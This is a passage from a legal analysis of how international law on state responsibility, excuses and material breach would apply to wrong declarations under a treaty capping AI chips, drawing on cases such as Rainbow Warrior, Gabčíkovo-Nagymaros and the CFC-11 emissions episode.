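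Under this wording, it is less clear whether a careless ministry that declares the right number by luck has breached its duty. Article 14 of the 2001 Articles provides that a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs, which suggests that there is no breach until a declaration is wrong. On another reading, the clause requires adequate checks even if the declaration is right, so their absence is already a breach. Negotiators who want inspectors to be able to act before an error occurs should add a separate duty to maintain a counting system.

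**"Each party shall declare, to the best of its knowledge, the number of AI chips on its territory."** The required result is now a declaration that matches what the state knows. Nobody in the government knew about the missing servers, so there is no breach. There probably would be one if the customs service had the right number and failed to pass it on, because international law treats the state as a unit.

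It is also doubtful whether "to the best of its knowledge" obliges a state to investigate. A good-faith reading should rule out deliberate ignorance but does not clearly require routine checks. The wording therefore gives the most protection to ministries with poor records, as would a ban on knowingly false declarations. Negotiators might still accept the phrase in a compute agreement if a stricter duty would keep important states out.

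The three wordings lead to much the same answer once the other parties have shown the government convincing evidence of the missing servers. If it declares 1,000,000 again the following year while the same chips are still on its territory, it gives a wrong number, fails to take appropriate measures and contradicts what it now knows.

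## When a private company's false figures put its state in breach

Suppose the supplier in the last example left the 3,750 servers out of its returns on purpose, not through a software fault, because it had imported them illegally. The ministry then passed on the false total in good faith. International law would not normally treat the company's lie as an act of the state. This seldom protects the state, because it may have broken a duty of its own by passing on a false total.

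### The general rule

A state is responsible for its own organs and for people who act under their direction, instigation or control. The International Law Commission argued against attributing to a state everything that its nationals and companies do, though it considered this possible in theory. It reasoned that responsibility should cover only conduct that engages the state as an organisation, and that the law should recognise that private persons act on their own account.

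An early authority is the Tellini case of 1923, in which assassins on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission marking the border between Greece and Albania. Jurists appointed through the League of Nations advised that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it or to bring the culprits to justice.

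A company that files false returns is normally acting for itself, as the assassins were. Three of the exceptions in the 2001 Articles could apply to a declaration.

### Three exceptions

Under Article 5, the conduct of a body outside the government counts as the state's if domestic law empowers the body to exercise governmental authority and it is acting in that capacity. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing is an act of the state but whose ticket sales are not. If a law put an industry association in charge of the national chip register, the association's errors in keeping the register would count as the state's. The state would remain responsible even if the association ignored the government's instructions.

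A company does not exercise governmental authority under Article 5 merely because it has to file returns. The Commission called the article a narrow category and said that general regulation of an activity is not enough to bring that activity within it.

Article 8 covers companies acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, so it applies if a ministry tells a company to leave certain servers out of its figures. It is harder to apply when a government has influence over a company but gave no such order. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court refused to attribute all of the contras' acts to the United States, because heavy subsidies and general control did not prove "effective control" of the operations in which the alleged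 violations occurred. In the *Tadić* case, an appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal later preferred a looser test of "overall control". The Commission pointed out that *Tadić* concerned the criminal responsibility of individuals, not the responsibility of states.

State ownership alone does not make a company's conduct attributable to the state either. The Commission cites a claim over property that Iran's national oil company had seized. Nobody proved that the government had used its ownership to direct the seizure, and the tribunal did not attribute it to Iran. A state-owned data-centre operator that hides chips from the ministry would therefore be treated much like a private one, unless the other parties could show that the government had used its control to keep the chips hidden.

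Under Article 11, private conduct becomes the state's if the state later acknowledges and adopts it as its own. The main example is the 1979 seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice did not treat the militants' initial attack as Iran's act, but it attributed the occupation to Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities had approved it and decided to continue it.

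Adoption requires more than approval. If a minister says he trusts the company's figures after they are challenged, he has probably not adopted the company's lie, particularly if he still believes the figures.

### Why attribution is often unnecessary

The Tehran case also shows how a state can be responsible even when private conduct is not attributed to it. Iran was already in breach before it adopted the occupation, because the government itself had done too little to protect the embassy or to end the seizure.

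The same reasoning applies to declarations. Under a clause such as "each party shall declare", the false total is the ministry's own act, whether the supplier lied or had a software fault. If the treaty requires the state only to regulate, breach again depends on whether the government made adequate rules and checked the returns with due diligence.

Negotiators can also make the state directly responsible for its companies' figures. The Commission accepted that a state may give a specific undertaking or guarantee that goes beyond the ordinary rules of attribution. A treaty could have each party guarantee the accuracy of all company returns, and a party could not then excuse a false return by showing that its ministry had checked it carefully. Governments with large private chip industries would presumably resist such a clause.

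### What the seabed opinion requires of a supervising state

The fullest judicial account of a state's duty to supervise companies is *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). "The Area" is the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. A private contractor needs a state sponsor to explore or mine it, and the sponsor has a "responsibility to ensure" that the contractor follows the rules.

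The Chamber read "ensure" as a duty of conduct, although the word sounds like a guarantee. It explained that treaties use the word as a middle course. Holding a state liable for every violation by persons under its jurisdiction would be unreasonable, it said, but relying only on the rule that private acts are not attributable to the state would be unsatisfactory.

The sponsoring state must adopt laws and regulations, back them with administrative measures, and make the contractor's obligations enforceable. The Chamber added that these measures may include ways to actively supervise the contractor. They must be in force for as long as the contract runs, and the state should keep them under review. The state has some discretion over the details but must use it reasonably and in good faith.

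A private agreement between the state and the contractor is not enough. The Chamber objected that other parties might never see such an agreement and could not invoke it against the state. A government that relied on a confidential deal with a cloud company for its chip figures would face the same objection.

A sponsoring state that has taken the required measures is not liable for damage its contractor causes. If it has not taken them, it is liable only if claimants prove that its failure caused the damage. The Chamber rejected both strict liability and the argument that the state should pay whatever the contractor cannot. It recognised that this could leave some damage uncompensated and suggested a trust fund to cover it.

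The exemption for states that supervise their contractors well does not cover a sponsoring state's "direct obligations", such as applying a precautionary approach and assisting the International Seabed Authority, which administers the Area. A duty to ensure that companies keep proper records resembles the duty to supervise, but a duty to submit an accurate declaration resembles a direct obligation. A state could therefore meet the first duty and still breach the second.

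The opinion may not fully apply as a precedent, because the exemption comes from the wording of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which a chip treaty might not copy. The requirement of damage is also an exception to customary law, as ITLOS noted. In any case, a trust fund would be of little use for declarations, since money would not help inspectors find the missing chips.

### From firm to inspectorate under the Chemical Weapons Convention

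The Chemical Weapons Convention already has the kind of reporting chain that a chip treaty would need. Many industrial chemicals can also be used to make weapons, so the Convention requires each party to declare plants that handle them above set quantities. Phosgene, for example, is a raw material for plastics and was a poison gas in the First World War. A party must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it in a year.

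In the United States, the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations require a company to work out whether its plant exceeds a threshold and, if so, to report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce. Reports on the past year's activities are due by the end of February. The government compiles them into a national declaration for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under the Convention, the declaration must arrive within 90 days of the end of the year, so officials have only about a month to check the companies' reports.

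OPCW inspectors then visit some of the declared plants and compare what they find with the declaration. Both exporting and importing states report their trade in the listed chemicals, which gives the OPCW a further check. Companies must keep their records for years and correct errors in their declarations, and they face penalties if they do not comply.

The company is not a party to the Convention and owes its duties to the United States under American law, while the United States owes the declaration to the other parties. A company that files a false return commits an offence under American law, and the return can also make the national declaration inaccurate and put the United States in breach of the Convention. Fining the company does not correct the declaration. The Convention separately requires parties to pass implementing laws, so a state with no reporting rules for its companies would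 be in breach even if its figures were accurate.

The first step is the weak point, because a plant that nobody reports does not appear in the national declaration, so inspectors have no declared site to visit. The international ozone regime had a similar problem on a much larger scale.

### The CFC-11 case

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used widely to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone, and the parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out CFC production worldwide by 2010. In 2018, scientists reported that the amount in the atmosphere had been falling more slowly since 2012, which suggested that emissions had risen.

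In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced much of the rise to eastern mainland China. They combined frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with models of how the atmosphere carries the gas. They estimated that the region emitted 7.0 ± 3.0 gigagrams (1 gigagram is 1,000 tonnes) a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The margin is one standard deviation. At two, the range is 1 to 13 gigagrams, so it was much more certain that emissions had risen than by how much.

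The increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Rigby and colleagues found no significant increase in the other regions they could observe, but few monitoring stations were near other possible sources. China was therefore identified partly because there were stations downwind of it, and a country without them could have hidden similar emissions.

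Air measurements cannot identify a factory, and they do not directly distinguish new production from leaks out of old foam. Rigby and colleagues thought new production and use were the likely cause. Dialogue Earth reported that the Protocol's technical panel also considered unreported manufacturing the most likely explanation but did not conclude who was responsible.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, published a report in July 2018 that blamed Chinese makers of polyurethane foam. According to a Chinese embassy letter described in the group's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, the authorities investigated 19 foam companies. They found no CFCs at 12 and CFC-11 at one, and were still investigating the other six. They also uncovered two illegal producers.

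The government presented the problem as one of rogue firms. China Daily reported official figures showing 24 cases of illegal manufacture of ozone-depleting substances, 44 of illegal use and five of illegal sale between 2010 and mid-2018. Fourteen of these cases involved CFC-11, and the authorities seized 84 tonnes of it. In the second half of 2018, officials checked 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 in raw materials at ten. They also destroyed two illegal production sites and seized 29.9 tonnes.

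The campaigners did not think this explained enough. Clare Perry of the Environmental Investigation Agency told Cooling Post that China had found only three illegal production sites, all fairly small. The Protocol's experts had estimated illegal production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. Production can far exceed emissions because foam traps most of the gas for years. The amount seized at a plant is only what was there that day, so it is a poor measure of the plant's output. Even so, the known sites do not account for most of the estimated production.

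**The treaty bodies' response.** In *Decision XXX/3*, published by the UN Environment Programme, the parties expressed "serious concern" in 2018 and asked their scientific panel for a report, but did not name China. According to Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*, the parties also told the secretariat to consider how to respond to illegal production, in consultation with the fund that helps developing countries comply. Climate Home News thought this could lead to either financial penalties or more support.

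In 2019, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2019), some parties wanted to review institutions and processes, while others wanted to concentrate on accountability and unanswered questions about the illegal production. The title of UNEP's *Decision XXXI/3* refers both to the emissions and to the "institutional processes" that the parties wanted to improve. Later decisions, listed by UNEP, dealt with gaps in atmospheric monitoring.

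China tightened enforcement. By September 2019 it had trained 370 local enforcement officers in skills such as inspection and using portable detection equipment, according to a UNEP meeting document. Ten chemical producers had set up a hotline and a reward fund for whistle-blowers.

Emissions fell quickly, and measurements from Gosan and Hateruma put eastern China's emissions at 5.0 ± 1.0 gigagrams in 2019, compared with about 7.2 before the rise. These measurements show that the increase had ended, but they don't show who caused it.

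### What the case implies about a state that did not know

No international court has decided whether China breached the Montreal Protocol over CFC-11, and the published measurements do not show what officials in Beijing knew. Whether China was in breach would depend on the Protocol's wording, under which each party "shall ensure" that its calculated level of production stays within a limit. For CFCs, that limit is now zero, apart from narrow exemptions.

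Secret factories that push national production over the Protocol's ceiling probably put a state in breach, even if its government was diligent. A government could reasonably argue otherwise, because the Seabed Disputes Chamber read "ensure" as a duty of effort and the word might have the same meaning in the Protocol. But the seabed rule concerns how a contractor behaves, whereas the Protocol limits the national total, which includes illegal output. The Protocol also requires parties to report their annual production, and a figure that leaves out a secret factory is wrong whether or not the ministry had heard of the factory.

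If the duty is one of effort, the evidence on whether China met it is mixed. China had prosecuted offenders before 2018, and 84 tonnes in more than eight years may have looked like a minor problem. But fourteen cases were a warning that an illegal market existed. The rapid fall in emissions suggests, though it does not prove, that closer inspection could have worked earlier.

It also matters which officials did not know. If a local inspector had known of an illegal plant and kept quiet, his silence would have been an omission by the state, even though the central government was unaware of the plant. A plea of ignorance would have to cover every office whose job included finding the plant.

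A state also cannot plead ignorance once it has good reason to doubt its figures. After scientists and campaigners published their findings in 2018, China could no longer treat its existing figures as reliable without investigating. Inspectors raided sites in Liaoning and Henan that August. If the government had refused to investigate, it would have been much harder to describe the problem as private crime.

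A chip treaty would have no equivalent of the station at Gosan, because undeclared chips in a warehouse emit nothing that a neighbouring country can measure. The other parties would depend on sales records, customs data and informants. A ministry that relied on company returns might therefore file false declarations for years before it had reason to doubt the companies' figures.

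## Force majeure, distress and necessity as excuses for wrong declarations

A state that breached its treaty by filing a wrong declaration can escape responsibility if one of the excuses in the 2001 Articles ("circumstances precluding wrongfulness") applies. Consent, self-defence and countermeasures all depend on what another state has done, so a state that got its figures wrong would have to rely on force majeure (it could not perform), distress (an official broke the rule to save lives) or necessity (the state broke the rule to protect a vital interest).

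Distress and necessity both involve knowingly breaking a rule because obeying it would do too much harm. A ministry that miscounts chips by accident has not chosen to break a rule, so force majeure is the only one of the three excuses with much bearing on honest error.

### Force majeure

Article 23 requires that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, make it materially impossible to perform the obligation. Suppose an earthquake destroys the office that holds a country's chip register two weeks before the annual declaration is due. The government could easily show an event beyond its control, since the International Law Commission lists earthquakes among its examples, along with floods and the loss of territory to an insurrection.

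Impossibility is harder to show. The data centres are still standing and the companies probably have copies of their returns, so the ministry can rebuild the register in, say, four months. The earthquake therefore excuses a late declaration but not a permanently missing one. It also does not excuse presenting a guess as a count, because nothing forced the ministry to do that.

Force majeure requires more than difficulty in meeting an obligation. In the Russian Indemnity arbitration of 1912, the Ottoman Empire blamed its late payment of a debt to Russia on its desperate finances. The tribunal accepted that a state could plead force majeure in principle, but found that paying some 6 million francs had not been impossible. A ministry that missed its deadline because of budget cuts would fail for the same reason. The plea sometimes succeeds. After Greece requisitioned a French company's lighthouse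 in 1915 and enemy action later destroyed it, an arbitral tribunal refused to make Greece restore it.

A state cannot rely on force majeure if its own conduct played a substantial part in causing the situation. A decision that was reasonable at the time and looks unwise only in hindsight does not rule out the plea. Keeping the only copy of the register in a known earthquake zone looks more like neglect, which the Commission said the excuse does not cover even if the harm was accidental. In one of its examples, from 1906, a bullet from a French warship's rifle practice killed an American officer on a passing ship. Both sides could treat the death as an accident, but the United States obtained reparation because it blamed the French officers for not taking proper precautions.

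A state also loses the excuse if it unequivocally accepted the risk. A treaty clause in which each party guarantees its companies' returns would probably count as accepting the risk that those returns are false.

### The dropped clause on knowledge

Honest error would have been slightly easier to excuse under the Commission's 1996 draft, which also excused a state if an irresistible force or unforeseen external event made it materially impossible "to know that its conduct was not in conformity with that obligation". The draft that the Arbitral Tribunal quoted in *Rainbow Warrior (New Zealand v. France)* (1990) already contained these words, but the 2001 text omits them.

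The Commission did not explain the omission in its commentary on Article 23, but its changed description of force majeure suggests a reason. In 1979 it wrote that states generally invoke the excuse for "involuntary, or at least unintentional conduct". In 2001 it described the conduct as involuntary, or at least involving "no element of free choice". A miscount is unintentional, but the ministry was free to count again, so the miscount fits only the 1979 description. Keeping the clause might also have made fault relevant again through the excuses, after the Commission had left that question to the terms of each obligation. The clause was also loosely worded, since a state that does not "know" that its conduct breaches an obligation may have misunderstood the law rather than the facts.

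The practical difference between the 1996 draft and the 2001 text is probably small. The 1996 draft required an irresistible force or an external event, so it didn't cover a clerk's arithmetic error. It might have helped a state if foreign hackers had altered its register without leaving a trace. Under the 2001 text, that state must argue that the attack made an accurate declaration impossible, and the other parties can reply that the ministry could have physically counted the chips.

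A state may still be able to excuse some factual mistakes. The Commission still cites First World War incidents in which airmen bombed neutral territory because of navigation errors, although it noted that the legal basis of such cases is not always clear. Where the airmen had been negligent, their government undertook to punish them and pay for the damage. A state that relied on these incidents would therefore have to show that careful officials would have made the same mistake.

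### Distress

Under Article 24, distress excuses an official who had no other reasonable way to save his own life or the lives of people in his care. The state must not have caused the danger, and the act must not be likely to create a comparable or greater one. Most cases have involved ships and aircraft that crossed a border to escape bad weather.

Suppose a government team is counting chips in a data centre when a wildfire approaches, and its leader orders everyone out before the count is finished. Distress could excuse the incomplete count, because the leader was responsible for the team, but it would not excuse failing to tell the other parties that the count was incomplete. The Commission said that distress does not remove other duties, such as giving information about a voyage or cargo. It cited a 1935 Canadian case in which a ship that entered port in distress still had to report.

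Distress could excuse a false figure only if telling the truth was itself dangerous, for example if gunmen forced a registrar to enter the false figure. Once she was safe, the government would have to correct the entry.

### The Rainbow Warrior award

France relied on both force majeure and distress in the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration. After French agents sank the Greenpeace ship in July 1985, killing one man, a New Zealand court sentenced two of them, Major Alain Mafart and Captain Dominique Prieur, to ten years in prison. The two governments then asked the UN Secretary-General for a binding ruling. Under the agreement that followed in 1986, France apologised, paid $7 million and promised to keep the two agents at a military base on Hao, a remote Pacific island, for at least three years. They could not leave "for any reason" unless both governments consented.

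In December 1987, a French army doctor examined Mafart on Hao for severe abdominal pains and recommended flying him urgently to mainland France. France asked for New Zealand's consent less than two days before the flight. New Zealand wanted its own doctor to see him first, but France would not let a foreign aircraft land on Hao, and it flew Mafart to Paris without consent. A doctor chosen by New Zealand examined him on arrival and agreed that he needed tests unavailable on Hao, but doubted that the case had been an emergency.

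Prieur left Hao in May 1988. She was pregnant, and the governments had agreed that a New Zealand doctor would examine her on the island, but an airline strike delayed the visit by a day. France then announced that her father was dying and flew her out that night, although New Zealand had refused to consent to her leaving for that reason. Her father died eleven days later. Neither agent went back to the island.

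In a diplomatic note, France had called Mafart's removal a case of force majeure. Its counsel later denied relying on force majeure, but its agent was less clear, so the Arbitral Tribunal considered the plea and rejected it. The test was "absolute and material impossibility", and a circumstance that made performance more difficult or burdensome did not meet it. France could physically have kept Mafart on the island.

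The Arbitral Tribunal set three conditions for distress. First, there had to be an extremely urgent medical or similar emergency, which New Zealand later recognised or the evidence clearly proved. Second, France had to return the agents once the emergency was over. Third, France had to try in good faith to obtain New Zealand's consent.

A majority of the tribunal held that Mafart's removal from Hao was not a breach. But New Zealand's doctors reported on 12 February 1988 that he could go back, and from that date France was in breach by keeping him in Paris. France argued that its military rules classed him as unfit for service overseas. The tribunal replied that he only had to stay on Hao, not serve there, and that domestic rules never excuse the breach of a treaty.

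Prieur's removal was a breach from the start, because France told New Zealand of a decision it had already made instead of seeking its consent in good faith. No medical report showed that her pregnancy required special care. Keeping her in Paris after her father's death was a further breach.

Sir Kenneth Keith, the arbitrator New Zealand had appointed, would have found Mafart's removal unlawful too. He accepted that France could have evacuated an agent for life-saving surgery after a shark attack without waiting for consent, but about seven days had passed between the first request from Hao and Mafart's arrival in Paris. He also noted that France had to report on the agents every three months and had not mentioned Mafart's July 1987 hospital stay in its reports. A fuller report would have given New Zealand some warning that a request might come.

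The Arbitral Tribunal did not order France to return the agents, because a majority held that the obligation had expired in July 1989. It treated its public condemnation of France as appropriate satisfaction and recommended that France contribute $2 million to a fund for friendly relations between the two peoples.

Mafart's case might not succeed under Article 24. The Commission observed that the tribunal had apparently accepted a serious risk to health, but limited the article to threats to life.

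### Necessity

Article 25 allows a state to break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the situation or if the obligation excludes the plea. The ICJ accepted necessity as customary law in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* but rejected Hungary's plea.

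The Commission worded the article negatively because states had abused the plea, most notoriously when Germany invoked it for occupying Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914. A more defensible example is Britain's 1967 bombing of the wrecked tanker *Torrey Canyon* in international waters to burn off oil that threatened the Cornish coast. Britain stressed that other methods had failed, and no state protested.

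A government might leave its largest data centres out of a declaration because it fears that a hostile state will sabotage them. The evidence must establish the peril objectively, so a general fear of spying would not excuse the omission, but specific intelligence about a planned attack might, even if some uncertainty remained. The government would also have to show that it had no other lawful option, however costly or inconvenient. It could perhaps have given the locations to the inspectors in confidence, or asked the other parties for extra protection.

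The other parties also have an interest in knowing where the chips are, and that interest may well be essential in a treaty meant to prevent dangerous training runs. They could add that the treaty implicitly excludes a plea of necessity, because everyone knew when they negotiated it that the declarations would reveal sensitive sites.

Necessity is even less likely to excuse a false figure. Openly withholding a location usually protects it as well as lying would, so lying is not the only way to protect it. The exception is a site whose existence is secret, but the other parties most need to know about such sites.

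### Limits on all the excuses

Article 26 rules out every excuse for breaching a peremptory norm, such as the ban on torture. The article does not affect a duty to declare chips, but a government that tortured company staff to obtain missing chip figures could not plead necessity for the torture.

Article 27 matters more for declarations. Under it, an excuse does not cancel the obligation, which applies again "if and to the extent that" the cause has gone. If the ministry in the earthquake example has reliable figures for half the data centres after two months, it should declare those without waiting for the rest.

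Article 27 also leaves open whether a state with a valid excuse must pay for material loss. The Commission explained that the state might otherwise shift the cost of protecting its own interests onto an innocent state. It left the states concerned to settle when compensation is owed. For example, the other parties might ask for the cost of satellite images they bought while the declaration was missing.

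### Why Article 48 on error does not help

Article 48 of the Vienna Convention, on error, concerns a state's consent to be bound by a treaty, so it does not cover later miscounts. A state can invoke the article only if its mistaken assumption was an essential basis of that consent. It cannot do so if its own conduct contributed to the error or if the circumstances should have alerted it to a possible error.

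Suppose a government accepts a cap of 1,000,000 chips because it believes it has 800,000, when it already has 1,200,000. That is an error about a fact at the time of joining, so Article 48 is at least relevant. The plea would probably still fail if the government's own bad count had caused the error. Even a successful plea would be a poor remedy, because it would invalidate the state's consent to the treaty, and a state that has miscounted usually wants to stay in and correct its figure.

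### Which errors could qualify

Force majeure, distress and necessity mostly suit declarations that are late or openly incomplete, because a state with a good excuse usually knows that it cannot comply and can tell the other parties. If a state files a wrong number that it believes is right, generally no obstacle forced it to do so.

| Problem with the declaration | Best available plea | Likely result |
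|---|---|---|
| Late because a disaster destroyed the register | Force majeure | Excused until the ministry can rebuild it, unless neglect caused the loss |
| No figures for a region that rebels control | Force majeure | Excused for that region while the government has no access |
| Incomplete because staff fled a threat to their lives | Distress | Excused until they can safely return |
| Sites withheld for fear of attack | Necessity | Rarely excused |
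| Wrong because hackers secretly altered the register | Force majeure | Doubtful if a physical count would have revealed the change |
| Wrong because a clerk miscounted or misread a definition | None | Not excused |
| Late or wrong because the ministry lacked staff or money | None | Not excused |

A government that files a wrong declaration because a company lied to it has a stronger claim to force majeure than one whose clerk miscounted, since the deceit comes from outside the state. But governments can foresee that some companies will lie, and inspections can often expose them, so the claim would usually fail. A deceived government would do better to argue, if the treaty's wording allows it, that the treaty required only a reasonable effort, which it made.

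## What makes a breach material under Article 60

When a state has no excuse for a wrong declaration, the other parties can suspend or end the treaty only if the breach is material under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention. Lawyers disagree about whether a small violation of an important provision counts as material. This matters for declarations because many errors in them are small, but the duty to declare is usually important.

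### Repudiation and essential provisions

A party commits a material breach if it repudiates the treaty without a ground in the Convention, or if it violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty".

A government repudiates a treaty when it tries to escape its obligations altogether. If it announces that it will send no more declarations because it no longer considers itself bound, it has probably repudiated the treaty. A wrong figure in a declaration is hardly ever a repudiation, even if the government lied, because a government that lies in a declaration is pretending to comply.

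Most disputes about declarations will therefore concern essential provisions. The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) shows that these include more than a treaty's central promises. The Commission preferred "material" breach to "fundamental" breach, the term used by an earlier rapporteur, Gerald Fitzmaurice, because "fundamental" might suggest that only provisions touching the treaty's central purposes counted. It pointed out that a party may have joined partly because of an ancillary provision it considered essential to making the treaty work.

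### Who may respond

The range of permitted responses depends on how many parties the treaty has and on what kind of treaty it is.

| Treaty | Who may act | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | The other party | Terminate the treaty, or suspend all or part of it |
| Multilateral | All the other parties, if unanimous | Terminate or suspend, either towards the state in breach or among all parties |
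| Multilateral | A party specially affected by the breach | Suspend all or part of the treaty towards the state in breach |
| Multilateral, where a material breach radically changes every party's position | Any other party | Suspend all or part of the treaty with respect to itself |

The rule in the last row was written with disarmament treaties in mind. If one party secretly rearms, a neighbour may need to rearm too, but doing so would also breach its obligations to the parties that complied. The International Law Commission concluded that such a neighbour must be free to suspend its obligations towards all parties without getting the others to agree.

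A treaty capping chips would probably be of this kind, which makes the definition of "material" unusually important. The wording refers to the character of the treaty, so once a breach is material, a party apparently does not have to show that the breach changed its position. If any slight error in a declaration were material, every party could suspend its cap in response.

Article 60 does not allow parties to suspend humanitarian treaty provisions that protect people, so one state's mistreatment of prisoners does not release another from its own duties to prisoners.

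### The procedure in Articles 65 to 67

A material breach gives the other side a ground to invoke for ending a treaty, but does not end the treaty by itself. The International Law Commission chose the words "invoke as a ground" to make clear that a party may not simply allege a violation and declare the treaty ended.

The party must notify the others in writing of what it proposes to do and why. It must then normally wait at least three months, though the International Law Commission allowed for a shorter period in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, the party may carry out the measure through a formal instrument. If another party objects, the parties must seek a solution by the peaceful means listed in Article 33 of the UN Charter, such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration.

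At the Vienna conference in 1968, thirteen states proposed compulsory conciliation followed, if it failed, by binding arbitration. Under the final Article 66, a party to a dispute about material breach can start conciliation after twelve months without a solution, but the conciliators' report is not binding. Switzerland also proposed that the treaty should normally stay in operation throughout a dispute, but the Convention contains no such rule.

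The three months may be the most useful part of the procedure when a chip count is disputed. They give the accused government time to recount, and the other governments time to find out whether the missing chips are in a warehouse or a secret data centre.

### Whether the violation itself must be serious

Read literally, Article 60 makes any violation of an essential provision a material breach, however slight, because "essential" describes the provision and the text contains nothing about the size of the violation. On the other reading, the violation must itself be significant. The American Law Institute took this position in 1987 in the third *Restatement* of US foreign relations law, an unofficial but influential summary.

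Both sides can find support in the drafting history. In the International Law Commission's 1963 report *Law of Treaties*, the rapporteur Humphrey Waldock proposed a test that mentioned severity. Except in cases of repudiation or refusal to accept agreed arbitration, he required a breach "so substantial as to be tantamount to setting aside any provision" of certain important kinds. This wording was gone by 1966, so a literal reader can argue that the Commission considered a severity test and dropped it.

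But the commentary on the 1966 text states that the Commission was "unanimous" in limiting the right to breaches "of a serious character". The members are unlikely to have abandoned a requirement on which they still said they all agreed. They may have assumed that violating an essential provision is always serious, and so not foreseen the problem of a trivial error in an essential report.

Under the Convention's own rules of interpretation, the text comes first. Drafting history can confirm its meaning, or determine it where the text is ambiguous or leads to an absurd or unreasonable result. A supporter of the second reading could argue that it is absurd or unreasonable to release eighty states from a cap over a typing error.

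There are also policy arguments for both tests. A literal test leaves less to argue about and makes it harder for a government to cheat in small steps, each too minor to count as material. A severity test makes it harder to use a minor breach as a pretext for leaving a treaty. The International Law Commission observed that states had often alleged violations to justify denouncing treaties for other reasons. Gradual cheating can be addressed under a severity test by judging a series of violations together, whereas a literal test has no obvious safeguard against pretexts.

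Some writers keep the literal reading but require a proportionate response, so that a slight violation justifies only a slight suspension. Others reply that Article 60 contains no such limit.

Chatinakrob (2018), in the student-journal essay *Material Breach and its Exception*, agrees with the view that a material breach requires at least a "substantial" violation. Ceylon had expressed concern in 1967 that it would often be difficult to tell whether a breach was material, according to AALCO, an intergovernmental legal organisation of Asian and African states.

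### How courts and tribunals have applied the test

An arbitration from before the Convention points towards a test of severity. After a war with Chile, Peru had agreed in the Treaty of Ancón to a plebiscite to decide which country would have the provinces of Tacna and Arica. Peru later claimed that it was no longer bound by the agreement because Chile had prevented the vote. The arbitrator, US President Calvin Coolidge, rejected the claim in 1925. He held that administrative abuses could end such an agreement only if they were grave enough to frustrate its purpose. Most errors in declarations are also administrative failures, and few are grave enough to meet that standard.

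South Africa governed South West Africa, now Namibia, under a League of Nations mandate. In 1966 the UN General Assembly declared the mandate terminated because of South Africa's breaches, and the International Court of Justice upheld that decision in its 1971 *Namibia* advisory opinion. According to *Separate Opinion of Judge Simma*, the Court treated the mandate as a treaty and said that Article 60 could "in many respects" be considered a codification of customary law. As customary law, the rule also applies to states that never joined the Convention.

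The Court described the Assembly as ending a relationship after a "deliberate and persistent violation" that destroyed the relationship's object and purpose. Because South Africa's breaches were clearly serious, the opinion does not establish how small a material breach can be.

Fitzmaurice, by then a judge, dissented. Chatinakrob reports his point that denying an obligation exists is different from repudiating it. The distinction could help a government that leaves old chips out of its declaration because it honestly thinks the treaty does not cover them, since it is not rejecting the treaty even if it has misread it.

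In May 1992 Hungary announced that it was terminating its treaty with Czechoslovakia on the Danube dams. One of its grounds was "Variant C", Czechoslovakia's plan to divert the river unilaterally. The Court held in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997) that only a material breach of the treaty itself could justify termination. A breach of another treaty, or of general international law, might justify countermeasures but would leave the treaty in force.

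Hungary had acted too soon, because building the works for Variant C was not yet a breach and Czechoslovakia did not divert the Danube until October 1992. Hungary had also given only six days' notice, and its earlier refusal to carry out the project weakened its claim. The Court said that Articles 65 to 67 generally reflect customary law and rest on a duty to act in good faith. A party that suspends a chip treaty because it expects a false declaration next month would also be acting too soon, and a party that had stopped filing its own declarations might weaken its claim as Hungary did.

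**The Interim Accord case (2011).** In a 1995 agreement, Greece promised not to object to its northern neighbour joining international organisations under the provisional name "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". In 2008, Greece objected to the neighbour's admission to NATO. When the neighbour sued, Greece argued in the alternative that it had been responding to earlier breaches by its neighbour, including hostile school textbooks, the renaming of an airport and negotiation in bad faith.

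In *Application of the Interim Accord* (2011), the International Court of Justice found that Greece had proved only one breach by the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia. A Macedonian army regiment had used a symbol from the country's former flag, although the agreement banned its use "in any way". Greece complained in 2004, and the use stopped that year. The Court held that the incident was not a material breach, and that Greece had not shown that its 2008 objection to the country's admission to NATO was a response to it.

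The Court did not explain why the incident was not material. It may have thought the ban on the symbol was inessential, which would fit the literal reading. The judgment fits a test of severity better, though, because it mentions the "incident" and when it ended but does not discuss how important the ban was to the agreement. Under either reading, a government that wants to leave a chip treaty cannot easily rely on an old error that the other side corrected when asked.

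**Croatia and Slovenia (2016).** In 2009 the two countries agreed to submit their border dispute to arbitration. In July 2015 newspapers published recordings in which Slovenia's representative discussed the tribunal's confidential deliberations with the arbitrator Slovenia had appointed. Both resigned. Croatia declared that it was ending the agreement because Slovenia had materially breached it.

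The tribunal continued with new members. In its partial award of June 2016, it held that Slovenia had violated the agreement but that Croatia could not terminate it, because a properly reconstituted tribunal could still settle the border, which was the agreement's purpose. A literal reader of Article 60 would have expected Croatia to win, since secret contact with an arbitrator breaks one of the most basic rules of arbitration.

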